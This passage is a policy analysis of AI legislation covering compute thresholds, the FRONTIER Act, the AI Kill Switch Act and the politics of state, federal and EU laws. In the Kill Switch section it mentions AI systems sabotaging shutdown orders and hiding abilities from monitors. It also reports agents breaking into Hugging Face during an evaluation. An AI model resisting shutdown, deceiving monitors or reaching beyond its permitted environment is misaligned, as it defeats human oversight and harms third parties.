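A threshold set in money makes it easy to identify which companies need the closest scrutiny, but scrutinising them is still difficult. An auditor in the middle tier only has to check whether a company follows its own framework. A verification organisation in the top tier has to decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, with no agreed figure for either.

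### The emergency order

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes two kinds of order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and expires after 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the Secretary issues the order. A final order needs a written finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and it expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it with a new finding.

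The company could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then challenge it in federal court in Washington. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. The power would cover developers in every tier, including a laboratory that sells nothing, but not a company whose models are all below 10^26 operations.

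The definition of "imminent" may be broader than the sponsors intended. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending". Because "present" describes the risk, the harm itself may still be far off. On that reading, the Secretary could suspend a model like GPT-6 Astra as soon as there was a material chance that it would contribute to a billion-dollar cyberattack, even if nobody was planning one. A court would probably read "imminent" more narrowly, but the bill could avoid the argument by referring to imminent harm.

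### A line that follows the largest run

Another way to stop a compute threshold from going out of date is to define it relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models a year would come within a factor of ten of that run's compute. Their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35, while the number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing.

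The count is stable because growth largely cancels out. Let f be the share of all training compute that goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, s the largest model's own share, and a the average size of the covered models as a fraction of the largest. Then:

number of covered models = f / (a × s)

Total compute doesn't appear in the formula, so if f is 90 per cent, a is 40 per cent and s is 15 per cent, the rule covers 15 models whether the largest run used 10^26 operations or 10^29. But the number of models covered depends on how concentrated the industry is. If the largest model used 5 per cent of all training compute, the rule would cover 45 models, and at 30 per cent it would cover seven or eight.

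A regulator could plan its staffing around such a rule, but a developer might not know whether the rule applied to it. Suppose the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 operations, which puts the threshold at a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25. A developer starts a four-month run of 8 × 10^25 operations and takes the required precautions. Two months later, a rival finishes a run of 10^27 and the threshold rises to 10^26. The rule no longer covers the first developer, even though the size of its run hasn't changed.

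This would be tolerable if everyone knew the size of the largest run. The record can only go up, so a developer that started below the line would stay below it unless it enlarged its own run. But many companies don't publish their training compute. If outsiders know only that the largest run used between 2.5 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations, a line set at a tenth of that is somewhere between 2.5 × 10^25 and 10^26, and a developer planning a run of 8 × 10^25 can't tell whether it is above or below the line, even on the first day. A secret run abroad could also move the line without anyone here noticing. So a relative threshold gives up some of the early notice and outside verification that Bommasani and colleagues count among the strengths of training compute.

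An agency could collect the figures confidentially and publish a threshold every January. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold that starts at a tenth of the largest run would end the year at a fortieth, which seems acceptable for the sake of certainty. But developers would then be following a plain number that an agency revises each year.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems by relative performance, counting any system that is no more than a year behind the best. Secrecy about compute is not an obstacle under this definition, because anyone with access to a released model can test it. However, somebody has to choose the tests, and a system can be classified only after it has been trained. The definition is probably also narrower than one based on a tenfold range of compute, because a factor of ten corresponds to about 20 months if compute grows fourfold a year.

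### Letting an agency change the number

A law can keep a plain number such as 10^26 operations and let an agency revise it. Developers then have one published figure to check, and legislators don't have to predict how the technology will develop. The agency's options depend on the powers and instructions it gets.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years, and could raise them but never lower them. This protects companies from a sudden expansion of the law, but it conflicts with the same section's instruction to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If 2 × 10^25 operations became enough to train a dangerous model,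 the Under Secretary would need Congress to lower the threshold. States couldn't easily step in, because the bill would bar them from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers.

Revising the threshold would also be slow, because a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule. If writing the rule and consulting on it took another year, the largest training runs would have grown eightfold in the meantime, so the agency would have to base the new threshold on how large it expected runs to be by then.

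Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to replace the measure as well as the number, in case compute stops being useful. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a "dynamic definition" based on capabilities relevant to the risks. This would let the law keep up with the technology, but the agency would face all the problems of a capability threshold.

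American courts could limit this kind of flexibility. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses the end of *Chevron* deference and the major questions doctrine. Under *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. An agency told only to regulate "frontier models" could therefore lose in court if it read the term too broadly. Its changes to a threshold would be easier to defend if the statute specified which numbers it may change and in which direction.

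Industry could also do some of the updating itself. Lawfare, a law and security publication, describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers, with government supervision and appeals to federal court. Such a body would have more expertise than most agencies and could probably write rules faster. But critics fear that the industry would capture it, and someone would still have to define "frontier developer" to determine who must join.

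### One plain duty: a kill switch

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. Congress, 2026) simplifies the obligation by requiring a company to be able to stop its AI system from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. A politician can explain this in a sentence, and an inspector can ask for a demonstration without anyone having to agree on which dangerous abilities the system has. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act.

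The bill's trigger is more complicated. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of compute to develop, at current American cloud prices. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. TechTarget, a technology news site, expects the revenue test to limit the bill mostly to major developers and the firms that build large systems on their models.

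A threshold set in dollars allows more computation as prices fall. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the price of an operation fell by 30 per cent a year, the same sum would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 two years later. This keeps ordinary models from crossing the threshold just because computing has become cheaper, but if officials apply the latest price to old training runs, a model could fall outside the law without having changed. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year and could broaden or narrow them.

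The duty is also more complicated in practice. Shutting down a model that a hospital relies on could hurt patients, so the Secretary would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. The Secretary would have 90 days to write the first rule. A switch also can't shut down stolen or downloaded copies. And the bill applies only once a company offers the system to others, so a model that stays inside the laboratory needs no switch, even though an escape might begin there.

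The Secretary could order a company to use the switch after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a system sabotaging an order to shut down, hiding an ability from its monitors, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. A company that ignored an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. An incident is easier to prove than a risk of one, so this power should produce fewer disputes over predictions than the FRONTIER Act's emergency order, but it may be used too late to prevent harm.

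The bill sensibly excludes incidents during structured testing, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and would do so less if every success could lead to a shutdown. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, less than two weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. OpenAI could argue that the break-in was part of a test, and the Secretary could reply that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment. The drafters could settle this by excluding only events that stay within the test's controlled environment.

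### Five developers

The following five developers are invented. Suppose that the largest training run so far used 2 × 10^27 operations and that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million.

- A large laboratory trained that model. It spends $8 billion a year on AI and has annual revenue of $20 billion.
- A newcomer built a model almost as capable with 4 × 10^25 operations. It spends $150 million a year and has revenue of $30 million.
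- A university used a public supercomputer to train a general-purpose model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and gives it away.
- A modifier downloaded an open model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and added 10^25 of its own. It spends $200 million a year on AI and earns $600 million a year from the resulting online service.
- A biology company trained a model only on DNA and protein sequences, with 5 × 10^24 operations. It spends $300 million a year on AI.

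| Developer | $1 billion a year on frontier research | FRONTIER Act | Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Plain 10^26, until revised | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Caught | Caught, top tier | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Newcomer | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| University | Missed | Caught, lowest tier | Missed | Caught | Exempt |
| Modifier | Missed | Probably caught, lowest tier | Caught if the original training counts | Caught if the original training counts | Probably caught |
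| Biology company | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

All five triggers cover the large laboratory but miss the newcomer, the case that should worry legislators most. An agency could cover the newcomer by lowering the plain compute threshold below 4 × 10^25, but the FRONTIER Act wouldn't allow that. An early New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act also covered any model that a developer made by distilling a frontier model. That would cover the newcomer if its model were distilled from the large laboratory's, but it would also cover tiny models made the same way.

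A financial test would spare the university from audits and fees, which makes sense because it has no AI revenue to pay for them. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. The FRONTIER Act's lowest tier seems about right for the university, because it requires a report but little else. That tier would apply only if a free release counts as making the model available "in interstate or foreign commerce".

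It is hard to say whether a rule based on compute covers a company that modifies another company's model. The FRONTIER Act adds the compute used in the original training to the compute used in later changes, so the modified model counts as a frontier model, but the company could argue that somebody else trained it. The Kill Switch Act is clearer because it covers whoever operates the system and earns money from it.

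The biology company falls outside both proposals partly by design. The FRONTIER Act covers only foundation models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger covers only research toward general abilities. President Biden's order would have covered the company because it set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. Congress could add a similar threshold for biology and a capability test for the newcomer, but the law would then need three triggers.

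## How threshold laws have fared in politics

Legislatures have passed several laws with technical triggers since 2023. When a bill has run into trouble, its opponents have usually objected to what it required, or to which government was requiring it, rather than to its complexity. A law with three triggers would still be hard to explain to voters.

### California's two attempts

SB 1047 passed the legislature easily in August 2024, by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the bill covered developers above its compute and cost thresholds, as well as anyone who spent $10 million or more developing or modifying a covered model.

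The duties were heavy. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers would have had to set up a governance programme before they began training, and also to test their models, be able to shut them down and hire outside auditors. Companies that rented out computing power would have had obligations too, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted, and a new state board would have overseen the scheme.

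Much of the opposition had nothing to do with the threshold. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, rejected the bill's premise, and its policy director said in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* that legislators were acting on "science fiction fantasies". Researchers called both risk forecasting and capability assessment unscientific in a statement publicised by the state's main business lobby (CalChamber, 2024). That complaint would apply even more strongly to a capability threshold. The researchers also feared that developers would stop publishing open models. Developers can't control what other people do with a model once its weights are public, so the prospect of a lawsuit might well persuade them to keep the weights private.

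Others thought California was the wrong government to act. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI wanted federal rules. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), from a business coalition, also asked for a national approach and said no amount of clarification could fix the bill. A simpler threshold would not have won over OpenAI or the coalition.

Representative Ro Khanna opposed California's SB 1047. Two years later he co-sponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which sets the compute threshold for its temporary pause at a tenth of SB 1047's. He may have come to see AI as more dangerous, or he may prefer a national law to a state one.

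In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom objected to the bill's threshold. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and for applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them.

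Newsom's complaint was that SB 1047 was inaccurate, not that it was too complicated. A law that followed his suggestions would have been more complicated, because it is much easier for an official to check a training budget than to check every setting in which customers use a model.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. The table compares the two.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
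|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Money | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million, for the main duties |
| Central duty | Test the model and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Duties on cloud companies | Yes | No |
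| New oversight board | Yes | No |

SB 53 does not address Newsom's objections to the threshold. It still leaves out small, specialised models and takes no account of how people use large ones. Its revenue test even limits the main duties to the biggest companies. If size had been the decisive problem, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well.

The two decisions are easier to reconcile if Newsom objected to combining a crude trigger with strict duties, which Heim and Koessler also advise against. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he did not raise model size again. He praised the law's balance between innovation and safety, and encouraged the Legislature to align it with any later federal standards while keeping its "high bar".

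Legislators softened SB 53 further before the final vote. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the late changes, which included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, that is about 0.2 per cent of revenue. The changes also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the requirement that companies publish risk assessments of models they use internally. Instead, companies send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential.

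The provisions that remained were close to what leading developers already did. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said in a release that SB 53 would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 after considering the lessons of SB 1047, and KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. It backed the bill despite seeing gaps in the compute threshold, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53*.

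Newsom was also involved much earlier. After the veto he set up a group of experts, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise on a new law. Li had vocally opposed SB 1047 (Fortune, 2024). She and her two co-leads later praised SB 53 for its "trust but verify" principles (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). A sponsor of SB 53 told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). That involvement would have made a veto unlikely.

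### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way within a single bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

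The amendments dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also replaced a test based on spending on compute with California's $500 million revenue test. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It remains stricter than California's in some ways, such as giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by enacting SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028. Critics of SB 1047 had said that outside audits, among other duties, would stifle innovation. The Illinois law is therefore evidence against the view that threshold laws pass only when they require little more than disclosure.

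The delay until 2028 probably made the audits easier to accept, and it also gives time to develop the methods and train the assessors they need. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the audits and severe-risk tests in one proposed federal framework rely on methods that do not exist yet, and that there are too few certified assessors to carry them out. It estimates that closing these gaps will take several years.

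### Europe's bargain

In Europe, a compute threshold helped a law pass. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use and had no special rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the European Parliament wanted to impose duties on everyone who built such models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had a promising start-up to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha.

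Negotiators reached a compromise that December, with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavy ones only for those posing systemic risk. They used training compute to separate the two groups. At the time, the Commission thought a threshold of 10^25 operations would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, so the strictest rules would fall mainly on American companies.

Without that threshold, Parliament might have had to choose between burdening every developer and giving up binding duties on the largest models. The threshold served a political purpose as well as a technical one, which helps explain why France and Germany later asked for it to be raised. It spared their companies in 2023 but would spare fewer of them as training runs grew.

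The EU's duties are also heavier than California's, since providers above the threshold must assess and reduce their models' risks. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to judge how strictly the Commission will use these powers. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission's first cases are more likely to concern newer ones.

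### The federal dispute over state laws

The compute threshold has attracted little opposition in Washington, where the argument is mainly about preemption, or how far a federal law should override state ones. President Trump has tried to limit state regulation without a statute. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

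Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill.

Trump's Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licensing by federal agencies before a new model's release, though it includes national security measures, The Standard reports. The order does not bind Congress, which could still create a licence by statute, but it is a good indication of which bills Trump would veto.

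His alternative is a voluntary accord, which he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord has a simple trigger, since it covers the companies that signed it and doesn't require anyone to count operations. But it leaves out every newcomer, and no court can enforce it.

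Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 4 June 2026. The draft defined a "frontier developer" as one that met California's compute threshold and had revenue above $50 million. It placed the main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million.

Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes a draft with duties well beyond California's. Large developers would have needed a licensed outside organisation to verify their compliance twice a year, and could have paid up to $1 million a day for violations. In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though states could still have regulated how people use AI.

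Critics attacked the exchange far more than the threshold. Mollenkamp quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, as saying that the draft turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, said it would applaud a serious effort to regulate AI but not one that restricted what states could do. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the provision to get state measures struck down in court.

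NetChoice, an industry group that generally supported the effort, raised the clearest objection to the duties. It disliked the "aggressive auditing regime" and worried about companies' trade secrets. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, names two other industry associations that supported the draft.

The draft ran to 269 pages and covered school curricula, fraud and job statistics as well as frontier models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, notes that it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors dealt with this by splitting it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules for frontier models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

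The new bill, the FRONTIER Act, would still override state laws, but only on transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected in June to overriding state laws, endorsed the bill after the sponsors changed it, according to a release from Trahan published by Capitol Releases. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to another release on Capitol Releases. Otherwise, developers could go for months with neither set of rules.

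Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was less satisfied. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the remaining preemption and to the loss of the June draft's whistleblower protections.

After the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, Trahan began rewriting the bill. Her summary of 19 November proposes "floor preemption", which would let a state law stand if it is more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the start of December. The full text had not been published by the end of November.

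Under the bill as introduced, officials could never lower the compute threshold. A federal floor would let states pass more protective laws, so a state could cover smaller models without waiting for Congress. But "more protective" will be hard to define. Suppose a state requires every developer above 10^25 operations to publish a safety framework, while federal law requires audits from large developers above 10^26. The state law covers more developers but requires less of each. A court could treat it as more protective for the developers that federal law misses and less protective for the rest, but Congress would do better to settle the question in the statute.

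The change also removes much of what industry would gain. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wants a single set of national rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions.

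*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a more modest case for preemption. He said the aim was a harmonised national approach, and that preemption was not really an objective for its own sake. He worried that states would define AI products differently. This is less of a problem for frontier models, because California, Utah's failed bill and both federal proposals all use a threshold of 10^26 operations. The duties differ more, but a company that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's ordinary deadline.

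Democrats cannot pass a stronger bill alone. They hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, the Senate's usual means of blocking a vote, so Trahan's bill would need four Republican senators even if every Democrat supported it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. This is presumably why Obernolte's support still matters.

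### Testing the explanations

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all passed with compute thresholds, so a technical trigger alone doesn't prevent a law from passing. Colorado's 2024 AI Act had no compute threshold and applied instead to AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. It still ran into trouble, including lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Laws that impose heavy duties seem to attract opposition regardless of what triggers those duties.

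Light duties help a threshold bill, but they don't guarantee that it passes. Utah's HB 286 used the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and asked large developers mainly to publish plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. Then the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, withdrew it and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

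Industry support only partly explains why SB 53 became law. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and OpenAI all opposed the bill or wanted it changed. Anthropic's endorsement probably helped, because legislators could point to a leading developer that was willing to comply. But Anthropic liked SB 53 partly because its duties differed from SB 1047's, so the effect of the endorsement is hard to separate from the effect of lighter duties.

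The incidents of 2026 came too late to explain most of these laws. California and New York acted in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois legislators had passed their bill before the Great American AI Act draft came out in early June. OpenAI's agents did not break into Hugging Face until July.

The break-in may have helped the FRONTIER Act. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a commentary on the bill, opens with the incident. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited it when she and her colleagues introduced the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. She had already supported the June draft, but the incident gave her a better argument for the bill. The break-in perhaps also made it harder for others to dismiss the danger as science fiction, though it did not settle the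 dispute over preemption.

The attitudes of governors and the president explain more of the American cases than any of these factors. Newsom vetoed a bill that had passed easily, then signed one that his office had helped shape. Hochul signed the RAISE Act after winning amendments, and Fiefia's bill died after the White House opposed it. Governors and presidents seem to worry more than legislators about losing or hindering AI companies, perhaps because voters hold them responsible for the economy. If so, the FRONTIER Act's prospects depend more on whether Trump would sign it than on how its threshold is worded.

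Complexity may still hurt a bill's chances. The American bills that got furthest all used one compute figure that drafters could copy, and most added a simple test of revenue or cost. Legislators may have discarded more complicated triggers before any vote. A law with separate tests for compute, biology and dangerous capabilities has not yet been tried.

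## How bans have fared in politics

Supporters of a ban think a simpler law would do better politically. They argue that the public prefers bans, that bans unite people who agree on little else, that this support can become law, and that a simple ban is hard to weaken.

### What voters say they want

The Future of Life Institute paid for a poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 to accompany its Statement on Superintelligence. The pollsters described superhuman AI as systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 per cent said nobody should ever develop it. Another 34 per cent would allow it only once it was confirmed that people can control it and make it safe. So fewer than a third wanted a permanent ban like the one in Sanders and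 Casar's bill.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in an institute press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result. In the full findings, published as *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 16 per cent of adults would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

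The pollsters quizzed people on what AI can already do. Of the best scorers, 79 per cent called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of the worst, so opposition doesn't seem to come mainly from ignorance. But people who use AI every day, or work in technology, were more open to unrestricted development.

The table lists this poll with others from 2026, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

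| Poll | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How anyone should develop superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only once shown to be safe |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| The same | The same | A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
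| Data for Progress, September 2026, in Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose the Sanders-Casar proposal | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026, in The Blaze | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| YouGov for CBS News, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development | Slow it down; very few would stop it |

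Support for a pause was 68 per cent in a Data for Progress poll and 48 per cent in a Politico poll taken within about a week of it. Part of the gap comes from people who had no opinion. Without them, support is about 73 and 61 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. The rest may come from the questions, since Data for Progress asked about a specific plan with new safety rules at the end of the pause.

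The June survey is the most useful because it compared a ban with mandatory standards as well as with no regulation. Respondents preferred standards to either, which makes a ban their second choice. But they preferred a ban to no regulation by more than three to one, which is encouraging for supporters of a ban because Congress has passed no standards.

In the same survey, 57 per cent of voters preferred to ban a local data centre when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules. Support for an identically worded ban fell to 38 per cent when the alternative came with safety requirements and help for displaced workers.

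Supporters of a superintelligence ban can fairly object to the survey's wording. The ban it described would have stopped every system more powerful than today's until research proved it safe, which is much broader than a ban on superintelligence. The competing option promised guardrails against bioweapons and against AI evading human control, so respondents who believed that promise had little reason to want more. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to inflate support, and this one mentioned no downsides, but many voters probably distinguish superintelligence from the next version of a chatbot. They may want standards for the chatbot and a ban on superintelligence, but the survey's forced choice did not include that combination.

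When polls ask voters to weigh caution on AI against the race with China, voters generally choose caution. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favoured developing AI carefully and 2 in 10 favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. According to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*, the AI Policy Institute tested five versions of the "better us than China" argument in 2023, and most respondents rejected each one.

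However, most people in the CBS poll also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. That goal is compatible with careful development and stricter rules, but it may not be compatible with a ban on advanced work. In a poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. This result helps advocates of strong rules, but it doesn't show that voters would accept a ban that China ignored.

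### An unusual alliance, mostly outside Congress

The Statement's supporters are unusually varied and include the Duchess of Sussex. Fortune (2025) lists Steve Bannon, the strategist and Trump ally, and Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Bush and Obama. Transformer adds five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the actor Stephen Fry.

The bill's supporters also include people who build AI. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press, in a story published by the Los Angeles Times, that the most likely outcome of current development was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as uninformed about the technology, though a few employees don't represent their profession, and their employers oppose a ban.

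The alliance is much narrower in Congress. The bill's sponsors by early November were Democrats and Sanders, an independent who sits with them. Bannon also opposes data centres and has attended a conference with Sanders, but he has no seat in Congress. By contrast, Crowell & Moring count 11 co-sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act, and the Kill Switch Act has a lead sponsor from each party.

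Republican voters are more open to restrictions than these sponsor lists suggest. In the Data for Progress poll, 63 per cent of them supported the Sanders-Casar proposal. Politico's poll found 2024 Trump voters almost evenly split, with 44 per cent for a pause and 40 per cent for continuing. A Republican legislator who backed the bill would be defying the president but not most of the party's voters.

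Democrats are divided as well. Senator John Fetterman called Sanders's data-centre moratorium "China First", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Axios asked likely presidential candidates in August about pausing AI itself. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her moratorium bill in the House but declined to comment on halting the technology. Khanna supported a pause on data-centre construction in three states and co-sponsored the superintelligence ban within weeks, so positions in the party may be changing quickly.

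### What the November elections showed

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and 33 per cent called them a major factor, which add up to the widely quoted 56 per cent. But Nazzaro and Frazin point out in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. The question also combined AI with data centres, so the result doesn't show how many people were thinking about superintelligence.

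In the same exit poll, 76 per cent of respondents opposed a local data centre, but this opposition did not always decide votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed having one nearby but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

Some winning candidates had made the subject central to their campaigns. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, opposed local data centres and called for a pause on AI development. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who wanted a moratorium, beat Governor Greg Abbott, who had announced a halt to new data-centre permits. These races suggest that candidates can win with such positions, but the positions may not be why they won, because it was a good year for Democrats generally.

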